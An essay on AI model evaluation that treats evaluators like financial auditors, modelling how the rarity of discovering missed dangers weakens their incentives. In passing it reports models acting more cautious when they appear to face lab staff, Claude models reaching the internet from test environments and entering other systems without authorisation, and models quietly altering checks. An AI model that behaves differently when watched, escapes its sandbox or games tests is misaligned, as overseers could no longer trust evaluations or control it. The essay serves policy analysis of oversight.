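# Auditing AI models for danger when missed dangers may never come to light

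## What AI evaluators certify and how a verdict can later be proved wrong

AI evaluation means testing AI models to establish what they can do, how they behave and what risks they carry. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluation methods that include red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), capability benchmarks and assessments of particular risks. An evaluator is a person or body, inside or outside the company that developed the model, that runs such tests and reports a verdict. Developers and governments increasingly consult these verdicts when deciding how to handle frontier models, the most capable models of the day.

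An evaluator can miss a danger by calling a dangerous model safe, or raise a false alarm by calling a harmless one dangerous. When financial auditors miss something, a bankruptcy or restated accounts often expose it within a few years. A missed danger in an AI model may stay hidden indefinitely, or come to light only in a disaster. How likely either outcome is depends a good deal on exactly what the evaluator certified.

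### Tests of capability and tests of propensity

A model's capability is what it can do when someone prompts, equips or trains it to do its best, while its propensity is what it tends to do in given circumstances. For example, a locksmith is capable of opening the neighbours' front door but may have no propensity to do so.

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something that would be harmful in the wrong hands. For example, to test whether a model can break into computers, an evaluator can set up a practice server with a known flaw, hide a line of text on it and ask the model to retrieve the text. This exercise, called capture the flag, comes from hacking contests. The evaluator runs it perhaps fifty times and counts the successes. Much of the evaluator's work is elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full capability by rewriting the prompt, supplying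 tools, allowing more time, or training the model further on similar tasks.

If the model returns the text, the question is settled. If it fails all fifty times, the evaluator learns much less. The evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 6%, since a model with a higher rate would fail fifty times in a row less than one time in twenty. But that bound holds only for the prompt, tools and time limit used in this test. Let *s(e)* be the model's success rate under elicitation method *e*. The model's capability is the highest value of *s(e)* over all the methods a realistic user could use, but the evaluator has tried only one or a handful of them. The elicitation gap is the difference between the success rate the test showed and the rate better elicitation would have shown. This gap cannot be negative, so a test result gives a lower bound on the model's capability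 but no upper bound. A failure after months of expert effort is better evidence of inability than a failure after an afternoon, but neither rules out success with another method.

A low success rate is not always reassuring either. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a user who can try a hundred times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

A propensity test needs circumstances that resemble real use rather than maximum effort. An evaluator might give a model a programming task with two contradictory requirements, so that no honest solution can pass the automatic checks, and then see whether the model reports the contradiction or quietly alters the checks. Suppose it alters them in none of 1,000 varied runs. The 95% upper bound on the rate is then about 0.3%, so a model that handles a million such tasks a day could still alter the checks in some 3,000 of them.

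Even that bound assumes that the model behaves in the test as it does elsewhere, and there is evidence against this. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported in August 2026. The researchers kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but when the user seemed to work at an AI lab, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the shift harder to spot. Small average effects do not make propensity tests worthless, but evaluators look a lot like lab employees, and extra caution in front of them would make a model seem better behaved than it is.

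### Three kinds of verdict

Evaluators' conclusions come in three forms: "the model cannot do X", "the model does not tend to do Y" and "the risk is low". Different evidence can prove each one wrong, and that evidence becomes available at different times.

The verdict "the model cannot do X" is the easiest to refute, because a single verified success is enough. To be checkable, it needs a stated limit on effort, such as "with a week of expert work and the usual tools", because with enough further training a developer could teach a large model many things it cannot now do. The refutation could come the next day, or years later when elicitation methods have improved. Someone has to attempt X with the same model, since success with a later version shows nothing about the earlier one, so a later evaluator can run a re-test only if the developer has kept a copy. A criminal might also refute the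 verdict by using the model to do X, but investigators would then have to work out which model the criminal used and how much it contributed.

"The model does not tend to do Y" is a claim about frequency, so one instance of Y does not refute it unless the evaluator said "never". Evidence for or against it comes from how the model acts in real use, and it accumulates from the first day of deployment if someone keeps a record and can recognise Y in it.

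Sometimes the evidence comes even earlier. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which their models went beyond the bounds of a test. Anyone who had certified that those models stay inside their test environments would have had to withdraw the verdict. Other tendencies could take much longer to show. If a model behaves a certain way only in a rare situation, there will be no evidence until that situation arises, and there may never be any if the behaviour includes hiding the traces.

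"The risk is low" is a claim about probability, and a single event can rarely prove such a claim wrong. Suppose an evaluator puts the yearly chance that a model causes a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, and the true figure is 1 in 100. There is still about a 90% chance of no catastrophe in ten years, and each year without one makes the mistaken figure look slightly better. If a catastrophe does happen, it favours the higher figure over the lower by ten to one. That is strong evidence, but it comes too late to help the people harmed. It also falls short of proof, since the evaluator can reply that a catastrophe was always possible, though unlikely.

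A risk verdict usually rests on claims about what the model can do, how it tends to act, how well the developer's safeguards hold and how many people would want to misuse it. Some of these claims can be checked much sooner than the overall verdict. An outsider who defeats a safeguard, for example, shows that one of the evaluator's premises was false, though the overall risk may still be low for other reasons.

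### Search, experience and credence goods

In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), the economist Phillip Nelson separated search goods, whose quality a buyer can judge by inspecting them before paying, from experience goods, whose quality the buyer can judge only by using them. A shopper can check the cut of a dress before buying it, but has to buy and eat canned tuna, Nelson's own example, to find out whether it is good.

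In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added a further class, credence goods, which have qualities that buyers cannot judge even after using them. A patient whose appendix has been removed feels much the same afterwards whether or not it was diseased, and would have to pay a second expert to find out. The surgeon who recommends the operation also sells it, and so may be tempted to sell unnecessary operations. Competition between surgeons does not reliably remove that temptation.

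A financial audit is a credence good on the day an investor reads it, because the investor can't tell from the signed opinion whether the auditor counted the stock. But Darby and Karni acknowledged that the line between experience and credence goods blurs when a quality becomes apparent in use only after a long time. Audits are a borderline case, because investors learn something about the auditor when a company collapses soon after its accounts were approved.

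AI evaluations vary widely in how likely their errors are to be discovered. A verdict that a model cannot do something dangerous works like a slow experience good, whose quality becomes clear only some time after purchase, if someone tests the same model again. If no one does, it is a pure credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot check even afterward. A verdict that the risk of a rare catastrophe is low remains a credence good for longer than most evaluators will be in business. In each case, what matters is the revelation probability, *r*, which is the chance that a wrong verdict is later exposed and traced to the evaluator. Both steps are necessary, because a disaster that nobody can connect to a particular test report does not damage the evaluator's record.

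Unlike a surgical patient, who wants to know whether the operation was necessary, a developer that hires an evaluator may be content with a favourable verdict whether or not it is right, and the people exposed to the danger are not party to the contract.

### Who evaluates frontier models, and who asks for it

Developers test their own models, and outside organizations test them too. METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, is best known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

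Government institutes also work together in an international network, which has published three joint testing exercises. Adan and colleagues classified what each of the ten member institutes did in these exercises and found that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's institute built new tasks and translated test data, but there is no record of it running a model. This can affect how often wrong verdicts are discovered, because a body that cannot run a test cannot repeat one. Adan and colleagues list the ability to run and repeat tests as a condition of independent evaluation, along with freedom from undue influence by developers.

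Demand for outside assessment grew quickly in 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the US government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026). Participation is voluntary. In September a coalition letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) was still urging the White House to publish the framework for these reviews.

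*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested in July that it resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, with a right to publish and access comparable to that of internal risk teams. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who have a badge and a desk at a company come to see its staff as friends and find it harder to criticise them.

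*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from Transparency Coalition, summarises AI audit laws passed in three states. The group campaigned for such measures. Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year and sets rules on access to the results and their publication. Virginia's HB 797 requires a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license auditors. California's SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for auditors, and its AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits.

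The Transparency Coalition describes the auditor's job as verifying that a developer follows state law on safety protocols. This verdict differs from the three above. A later inspector can check records, perhaps within weeks, to see whether the developer kept to its protocols, but a developer can keep to them and still have a dangerous model.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, has the same ambiguity. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and they agreed to four layers of control, which Mascellino sets out:

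- internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls operate as intended
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they identify

"Working" can mean that the company ran the procedures it promised to run. It can also mean that the procedures would catch a dangerous model. An auditor who certifies the second claim faces all the difficulties of a capability, propensity or risk verdict. The accord creates no new legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding.

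The accord also leaves open who may do the assessing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define a qualified assessor, specify what independence requires or set a rule for conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord's published terms do omit all three. There is also no settled professional standard for assessors, although researchers have proposed graded levels of assurance. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

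In early December the six companies each accepted deadlines of 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor and 31 January 2027 to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with any firm it calls an auditor.

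## How later discovery disciplines financial auditors

Listed companies must have an outside accounting firm check their annual accounts. The company pays the auditor, and thorough checking takes the auditor more time. Economists usually say auditors do careful work anyway because of what they stand to lose if the accounts later turn out to be false.

Linda DeAngelo's *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) gives the standard definition of audit quality as the probability, as assessed by the market, that an auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounting system and report it. An auditor who finds 80% of breaches and reports 90% of those has a quality of 72%. An auditor needs skill and effort to find a breach, and independence to report it, because the client may respond by hiring someone else.

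DeAngelo also argued that large audit firms have more reason to be honest because they have more to lose. Auditors spend heavily on getting to know a new client and earn the money back in later years, and a firm caught cheating loses the future profits from all its clients. Critics objected that nobody had shown that audits become cheaper as the auditor gets to know the client. The prospect of losing future profits also deters cheating only if the auditor is likely to be caught.

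### When careful work pays

Suppose an auditor can do extra checking at a cost of *c*. Without it, the chance that the auditor approves seriously false accounts is *m₀*, and with it the chance falls to *m₁*. A miss costs the auditor nothing until someone exposes it and traces it to the audit, which happens with the revelation probability, *r*. Let *L* be everything the auditor loses at that point, including damages, legal fees, fines and departing clients. The expected loss is then *m₀ × r × L* without the extra checking and *m₁ × r × L* with it, so the checking pays for itself if

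(*m₀* − *m₁*) × *r* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the extra work costs $1m and cuts the chance of a miss from 10% to 2%, and exposure would cost the auditor $50m (*L*). If half of all misses come to light (*r* = 0.5), the work saves the auditor 0.08 × 0.5 × $50m, or $2m, on average, which is twice what it costs. If only 2% come to light, the work saves $0.08m on average and the auditor loses money by doing it. Exposure would have to cost $625m for the auditor to break even at that rate. With *L* at $50m, the auditor breaks even when *r* is 0.25.

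Raising *L* can make up for a low *r* only up to a point, because an audit firm cannot lose more than it owns. Delay also weakens the incentive. If exposure comes ten years later and the auditor discounts future losses at 8% a year, the $2m falls to about $0.93m and the extra work is no longer worth its cost.

The same reasoning applies to reporting. An auditor who finds a fraud and doesn't report it makes a miss certain, at an expected cost of *r × L*. That cost is $25m when half of all misses come to light but only $1m when 2% do, and a client may well be worth more than $1m in future fees.

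The condition covers only the part of an auditor's motivation that depends on the truth coming out. It leaves out conscience, professional pride, and inspectors who can punish careless work whether or not the accounts were wrong.

### Bankruptcies and restatements

A company can hide losses in its accounts, but it still has to pay staff and lenders in cash. When the cash runs out, an administrator takes over the books and finds what is missing. Shareholders and creditors then look for someone to sue, and the auditor may be the only party left with money or insurance.

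Restatements, in which companies correct accounts they have already published, expose errors at companies that survive. Mayer Brown's *CAQ Report on Financial Statement Restatement Trends* (2024) explains the two kinds of restatement in American practice. In a "Big R" restatement, the company or its auditor has concluded that investors can no longer rely on the earlier accounts, and the company must announce this. A "little r" restatement corrects errors that were immaterial in the earlier accounts but would distort the current ones if left uncorrected.

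About 3% of companies a year made a Big R restatement from 2005 to 2024, according to *Data Points* (2025), a staff note from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates US auditors. Of the companies that made one, 29% had changed auditor in the year before, compared with 11% of companies in general. A new auditor may look harder at old figures because it has no earlier opinion to defend. But companies in trouble may also change auditors more often, and the note does not separate these two explanations.

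Restatements of both kinds are now rare. Ideagen's *Financial restatements report* counts 391 in 2025, down 18% from 477 the year before and the second-lowest total in twenty years. Companies may be making fewer mistakes, or people may be finding fewer of them. In 2021 more than 1,000 restatements came from special-purpose acquisition companies, which are shells that raise money to buy a business. US regulators had issued a statement that year on how these shells should account for their warrants, and errors that had attracted little notice now led to restatements. In 2025 only 13 restatements came from such shells.

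People with no formal duty to check a company's accounts expose much of the fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined every reported fraud at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that detection depended more on employees, journalists and industry regulators than on investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Access to information and the prospect of a financial reward both made people more likely to come forward. An auditor's *r* therefore depends heavily on how many other people could notice that something is wrong.

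### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trader in Houston, hid debts in a network of partnerships. It acknowledged an SEC inquiry into them in October 2001 and went bankrupt in December. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and audited about a fifth of large listed US companies. On 10 January 2002 Andersen admitted that its employees had destroyed documents from the Enron audit. Prosecutors indicted the firm in March, a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm did not recover.

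If investors rely on an auditor's reputation, news that damages that reputation should lower the share prices of the auditor's other clients, because their accounts now look less trustworthy. Chaney and Philipich tested this in *Shredded Reputation* (2002) with an event study, which measures how far share prices differ from what would be expected without the news. In the three days after Andersen admitted shredding Enron documents, its other clients lost value, and clients of its Houston office lost more. The average loss was $37.1m across 284 clients, or over $10bn in total.

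Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, dispute the explanation that investors punished Andersen's clients for having a discredited auditor. Oil prices fell sharply in the same three days, and Andersen's clients were in a different mix of industries from those of the other big firms. Together these produced worse returns for Andersen's clients, especially those in Houston. Two other Enron-related events also gave little sign of a reputation effect. The $10bn is therefore weak evidence of one.

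The indictment provides a second test. *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment* (Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou, 2006) found that clients' shares fell on that news too, and fell further where Andersen's fees from a client cast doubt on the auditor's independence. Among companies that quickly dismissed Andersen, shares did better if the replacement was another of the big audit firms. This pattern is harder to attribute to oil prices, though the indictment also meant that clients might have to find a new auditor in a hurry.

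Andersen's collapse may not show that *L* is very large, because prosecutors charged the firm with destroying evidence. A firm that had audited Enron just as badly but preserved its documents might have survived. The legal scholar Brickey also blames Andersen's high-risk legal tactics, which ended in its withdrawal from plea negotiations.

A Japanese case comes closer to isolating the effect of reputation, because lawsuits against auditors played almost no part there. In 2006 the financial regulator suspended ChuoAoyama, one of the country's largest audit firms, for two months over its failed audit of the cosmetics company Kanebo. Skinner and Srinivasan report in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* that about a quarter of the firm's clients left. The suspension also gave clients a practical reason to leave, so reputation may not account for all the departures.

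### Wirecard and EY

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9bn it had reported as cash probably did not exist. EY had approved its accounts for years, while reporters at the *Financial Times* questioned them. The missing money made it clear that the accounts had been wrong, but establishing what EY owes investors has taken much longer.

Thousands of shareholders sought damages from EY, and their claims went into a model case, which German law allows a court to use to settle questions common to many investors' suits. In October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice rejected shareholders' appeals against a Bavarian court's decision in the dispute (dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal*, 2026). It did so on procedural grounds, because the old version of the model-case law doesn't cover claims against an auditor (Schebitz's *Wirecard*, 2026). Lawyers for the investors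 welcomed the end of the model case and want to resume the individual suits that courts had suspended because of it (*BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard*, 2026). The criminal court in Munich plans to give its verdict on Wirecard's managers on 14 January 2027, after a four-year trial (dpa-AFX's *WDH/Wirecard*, 2026).

More than six years after the collapse, the investors' claims against EY are still in court, so the attribution half of *r* remains unresolved, although the discovery half was complete within days. An audit partner who expects to retire before such a case ends has less to fear from it than the firm does.

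Fines add little to *L* in most cases. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) puts the PCAOB's penalties for 2025 at about $17.6m, half the previous year's total. They were spread across 37 disciplinary actions, an average of less than $0.5m each. *Reward for failure*, by Brackley, Jabbour and colleagues, calculates that fines for poor audits in the United Kingdom averaged 0.16% of the revenue of the four largest firms between 2015 and 2022. If an auditor is to lose anything near the $50m in the worked example, most of the loss has to come from lawsuits and lost clients.

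### How much fraud stays hidden

Known frauds cannot show how many others stayed hidden. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated the number by treating Andersen's collapse as a natural experiment. After Enron, Andersen's former clients all had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for old frauds. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, and journalists also searched these companies for the next scandal.

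The researchers compared 353 large companies that Andersen had audited in 2001 with 2,404 that had other auditors. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody who started a fraud that early could have foreseen the extra scrutiny, so it cannot have deterred them.

The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were as likely as other companies to commit fraud, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among them. If *f* is the share of companies committing fraud and *d* is the chance that a fraud comes to light in normal times, the share of companies caught is *f × d* among other auditors' clients and *f* among Andersen's. Dividing the first share by the second gives *d*. For example, if 2% of other auditors' clients and 6% of Andersen's clients were caught, *d* would be one third.

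They made the calculation for four measures of misconduct:

| Measure | Cases | Estimated chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor brought to light | 21 | 0.29 |
| Restatements, leaving out clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 |
| Securities-fraud class actions | 63 | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement releases | 59 | 0.52 |

Their best estimate is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. It combines only the first two measures, because new auditors were well placed to find accounting problems but had little chance of finding, for instance, an undisclosed price-fixing scheme.

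The first assumption has some support, despite Andersen's later notoriety. On eight measures of fraud or its likelihood, the researchers found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse than others before 2001. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. If the scrutiny had only brought forward later discoveries, the other auditors' clients should have shown more of them in those years.

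The second assumption is almost certainly false, since some frauds must have escaped even this scrutiny. That makes the true chance of detection lower than the estimate. The figure based on auditors' own discoveries is fragile because it rests on only 21 cases, and it doubles to 0.59 when the researchers leave out communications and transport companies. The restatement figure barely changes with the same exclusion. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, because companies nearly always settle such suits before a court rules on intent.

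From these figures, Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10% of large US companies were committing securities fraud in an average year, and that 41% were misreporting their accounts in ways that went beyond clerical error. They caution that much of this misreporting may have been inconsequential. The data predate most of the effects of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened audit regulation, so the chance of detection may differ today. They also cite a 2018 estimate by Zakolyukina, derived from a model of how chief executives manipulate earnings, that the chance of detection is only 6%.

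*The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) is much more favourable to auditors. It judges audit opinions by how often companies later have to make material restatements, and concludes that the opinions' accuracy is "extraordinarily high". The market value lost around such restatements is about 0.025% of average market value a year. Dyck and colleagues put the yearly cost of fraud at 1.6% of the value of companies' shares, about sixty times as much, but their figure includes undetected fraud and fraud unrelated to accounts.

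Much of the disagreement comes from how each side treats audits in which no one has found an error. A measure based on restatements counts these audits as accurate. If only a third of errors are found, a known error rate of 3% corresponds to a true rate of about 9%. Restatements alone therefore cannot establish that auditors rarely miss anything, though the market losses may well be as small as Doxey and colleagues say.

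### Going-concern warnings

Auditors must give readers of the accounts a going-concern warning when there is serious doubt that the company can keep operating, normally over the next twelve months. Auditors can check this one judgment fairly quickly, because a year later everyone can see whether the company is still operating.

Auditors often fail to warn that a company may collapse. Brackley and colleagues looked at the last audit reports of the 250 largest publicly traded UK companies that collapsed between 2010 and 2022, and three in four contained no warning. Among the big firms, the share of reports with a warning ranged from 20% at EY to 38% at KPMG, and among smaller auditors it was 17%. Even of the 39 companies that had reported both a loss and debts greater than their assets, only 20 had received a warning.

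The accountants' professional body ICAEW replied that the research overlooked both the government's decision to drop audit reforms and directors' role in corporate failures, but neither point changes the count. A better defence of the auditors is that some companies fail because of events nobody could have foreseen, and Brackley and colleagues accept that auditors cannot predict every risk.

Auditors also often err in the other direction, by warning about companies that survive. Ideagen's *Going concern opinions* reports that 19.6% of US annual reports for the 2025 financial year carried a warning, and that more than 70% of those warnings repeated one from the year before. A company has to survive its first warning to receive a repeat, so if the number of warnings changed little between the two years, roughly 70% of the companies warned in 2024 were still filing accounts a year later. The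 true share is probably higher, because other companies recovered and no longer needed a warning.

A company's survival does not prove that an auditor's going-concern warning was mistaken. Like a credit rating, the warning expresses doubt rather than predicting failure, so a company can have a good year after a sound warning. The warning may also have prompted the owners to put in more money. Auditors still respond to the prospect of punishment. When Sweden's audit supervisor began imposing many more sanctions over going-concern reports in 2009, auditors issued more warnings both to companies that went bankrupt and to companies that did not.

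### How much truth finance gets

In finance, the truth about audits comes out late and only in part. The best estimate is that about a third of fraud at large companies comes to light. With *r* at one third, the careful work in the example above saves the auditor $1.33m and costs $1m, so it still pays. At the bottom of the confidence interval, 0.24, it saves $0.96m, slightly less than it costs. At Zakolyukina's estimate of 0.06, it saves only $0.24m.

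All of these figures overstate the incentive, because they measure the chance that someone exposes the fraud, and *r* also requires that someone hold the auditor responsible. Wirecard's investors are still trying to do that. But a very large fraud is more likely than a small one to end in a bankruptcy that nobody can overlook, and it brings the largest claims. The auditor's expected loss is therefore greatest when a missed fraud does the most damage to investors. Nobody has to commission a second audit to expose such a fraud, because a company that has run out of money cannot pay its bills, whatever its accounts show.

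## The argument that this discipline fails for AI evaluations

An AI model has no equivalent of running out of cash. A developer can go on selling a model with an undiscovered dangerous capability, and nothing forces anyone to look again at the report that cleared it. This difference leads to an argument that liability, reputation and inspection lose most of their force over AI evaluators:

1. Penalties and loss of reputation deter careless work in proportion to the revelation probability, *r*.
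2. A missed danger comes to light only if someone later elicits it from the model or it causes harm that investigators can trace.
3. For the gravest dangers this happens rarely or late, or else it comes with harm too large for any penalty to answer.
4. No other signal of the evaluator's care is good enough to take the place of the truth.

If all four premises hold, an evaluator who cares only about money and reputation has little reason to check carefully for the dangers that matter most. The argument as a whole is a reconstruction. Economists who study law developed premise 1 and part of premise 3 for wrongdoers in general, and writers on AI have stated other parts separately.

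### The four premises

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that a chance of escaping liability weakens deterrence, and that courts should award punitive damages to make up for it. *Deterrence and Damages* gives the usual formula, the multiplier principle, under which the ideal penalty equals the harm divided by the probability of punishment. If a third of wrong verdicts come to light, the penalty should be three times the harm, and if 2% do, fifty times.

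The same article adds that the probability of punishment usually falls as a defendant's behaviour improves. This probably applies to evaluators too, since a danger that a careful evaluator misses is likely to be hard for others to find. In the earlier audit example, extra checking cost $1m and reduced the chance of a miss from 10% to 2%, and exposure cost $50m. If 30% of all misses come to light, the checking saves $1.2m on average. If 30% of a careless evaluator's misses come to light but only 10% of a careful one's, it saves $1.4m. Premise 1 therefore slightly understates the incentive to check, but correcting it makes little difference when exposure is rare. If the two rates are 3% and 1%, the $1m of checking saves only $0.14m.

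Evaluators themselves accept much of premise 2. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, acknowledges in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* that behavioural tests can at best prove that dangerous capabilities are present, not that they are absent. A clean report therefore stands until someone finds a danger it missed. Researchers might still recognise such a danger from a model's inner workings without getting the model to act on it, although Apollo Research considered the tools for this very limited when it wrote. A whistleblower might also reveal that an evaluator suppressed a bad result, but honest mistakes would stay hidden.

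Premise 3 rests partly on the fact that nobody can pay more than they own. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000. If the evaluator in the example owned only $5m, the extra checking would save at most 0.08 × $5m, or $0.4m, even if every miss came to light, which is less than the $1m the checking costs.

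Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, which frees anyone who took proper care from liability. The careful evaluator then pays nothing for the 2% of dangers it still misses, so with $50m at stake, the *r* at which checking breaks even falls from 0.25 to 0.2. But a court can apply this rule only if it can establish what proper care was and whether the evaluator took it.

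In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish injurers who cannot pay from injurers whom nobody sues. Inability to pay caps *L*, the evaluator's loss on exposure, while escaping a lawsuit lowers *r*. A catastrophe could do both. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) points out that an award for an AI catastrophe would bankrupt the developer, and that the courts might no longer be working.

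Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller harm reveals it. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. If the jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2bn, so each plaintiff would receive another $20m in punitive damages. American law would have to change first, because it generally reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Weil also acknowledges that the remedy works badly if such smaller harms are unlikely. A $2bn award would also do little to deter an evaluator worth $5m, which could not pay it.

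Holding back pay is another way to give an evaluator more to lose. In *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, Biais, Mariotti and colleagues worked out the best contract for an agent with limited assets whose unseen effort makes large, infrequent losses less likely. The agent receives pay only after a long enough period without losses, and payments stop as soon as a loss occurs. But an evaluator on these terms would lose pay only if a loss actually occurred and the paymaster could see it.

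Premise 4 is the easiest to dispute, though outsiders do have little direct evidence of an evaluator's quality. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes test scores as stand-ins for capabilities that consumers cannot assess, and notes that regulators rely on public signals, incident reports and media coverage.

*Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) comes closest to a formal model of the problem. In it, a government wants good AI auditors but cannot tell them from bad ones. Good auditing costs one unit more than bad auditing. Good auditors catch 60% of unsafe companies and bad ones catch none, and companies know which kind they face before deciding how safe to be. Paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails, because companies behave safely whenever the auditor is good, so good auditors have nothing to catch. Bova finds it better to pay every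 auditor a subsidy and take it back from those who turn out to have missed an unsafe company. A subsidy of 1.2 units is then enough to make good auditing worthwhile.

This result assumes that the government discovers everything the bad auditors miss. If it discovers only a share *r* of their misses, the bad auditors keep the subsidy the rest of the time, and good auditing pays only if the subsidy exceeds 1/*r*. The subsidy must exceed three units if *r* is one third, and fifty if *r* is 2%. Bova accepts that the scheme needs a government that can monitor AI companies itself. Bova also expects few incidents if auditing works, which would leave regulators to judge auditors by proxy measures.

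Proxies may be good enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could punish careless work without knowing whether the auditor's verdict was right. If it can reliably recognise careless work, premise 4 is false.

### The strong form and the weak form

The strong form of the argument is that missed dangers never come to light, so *r* is zero and no penalty has any effect, however large. This is false as a general claim, because developers have already disclosed cases in which their models broke out of test environments.

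The weak form of the argument holds that the truth comes out too rarely or too late to reward careful work. This is enough for the conclusion, because the incentive condition fails long before *r* reaches zero. In the audit example, it fails as soon as *r* drops below 0.25. At the same 8% discount rate as before, checking also stops being profitable if half of all misses come to light but exposure takes more than about nine years, or if a third come to light but exposure takes more than about four.

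These thresholds depend on invented figures. If the extra checking cost $100,000 instead of $1m, an *r* of 2.5% would be enough. Rerunning an automated test may be cheap, while months of expert elicitation are expensive, so the weak form could be true of some tests and false of others.

### Capability, propensity and risk

The argument is weakest for capability verdicts, because a single success refutes a verdict that a model lacks a capability, and *r* depends on how many people try to produce one. Many security researchers will lawfully test whether a model can break into computers, but few people can lawfully test whether it can guide someone all the way to a working pathogen. A later evaluator may be able to test only separate steps of that process.

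For propensities, *r* depends on how often the relevant circumstances arise. If a model handles a million ordinary tasks a day and misbehaves in one of every million, a developer that keeps good records could notice within weeks, but a tendency that appears only when a rare opportunity arises may stay hidden for years. Apollo Research adds that if developers keep only the systems that pass every test, they may be selecting those that are best at deception. A long period without known incidents would then be weak evidence that the evaluator was right.

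The strong form of the argument is closest to true for risk estimates. Suppose again that an evaluator puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100. The chance of a catastrophe within five years is only about 5%, so unless other evidence turns up, *r* cannot exceed 5% over that period. Even at 5%, the extra checking in the audit example saves $0.2m and costs $1m. A good record is also slow to earn. Each year without a catastrophe favours the lower figure by a factor of only about 1.009, so the evaluator would need about 330 such years, across all the models it had assessed, for the record to favour that figure by twenty to one.

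### Objections

Financial auditing survives even though, on the best estimate, about two thirds of fraud at large companies stays hidden. This is a fair objection to the claim that discipline requires an *r* close to 1. But a huge fraud tends to end in bankruptcy, and the auditor and its insurers can usually pay part of the claims. Nobody could pay for the worst AI disasters. It is also hard to know how far AI evaluation falls short of finance. Dyck and colleagues used Andersen's collapse to estimate how much fraud stays hidden, and a similar estimate for AI would require someone to re-examine a large batch of approved models.

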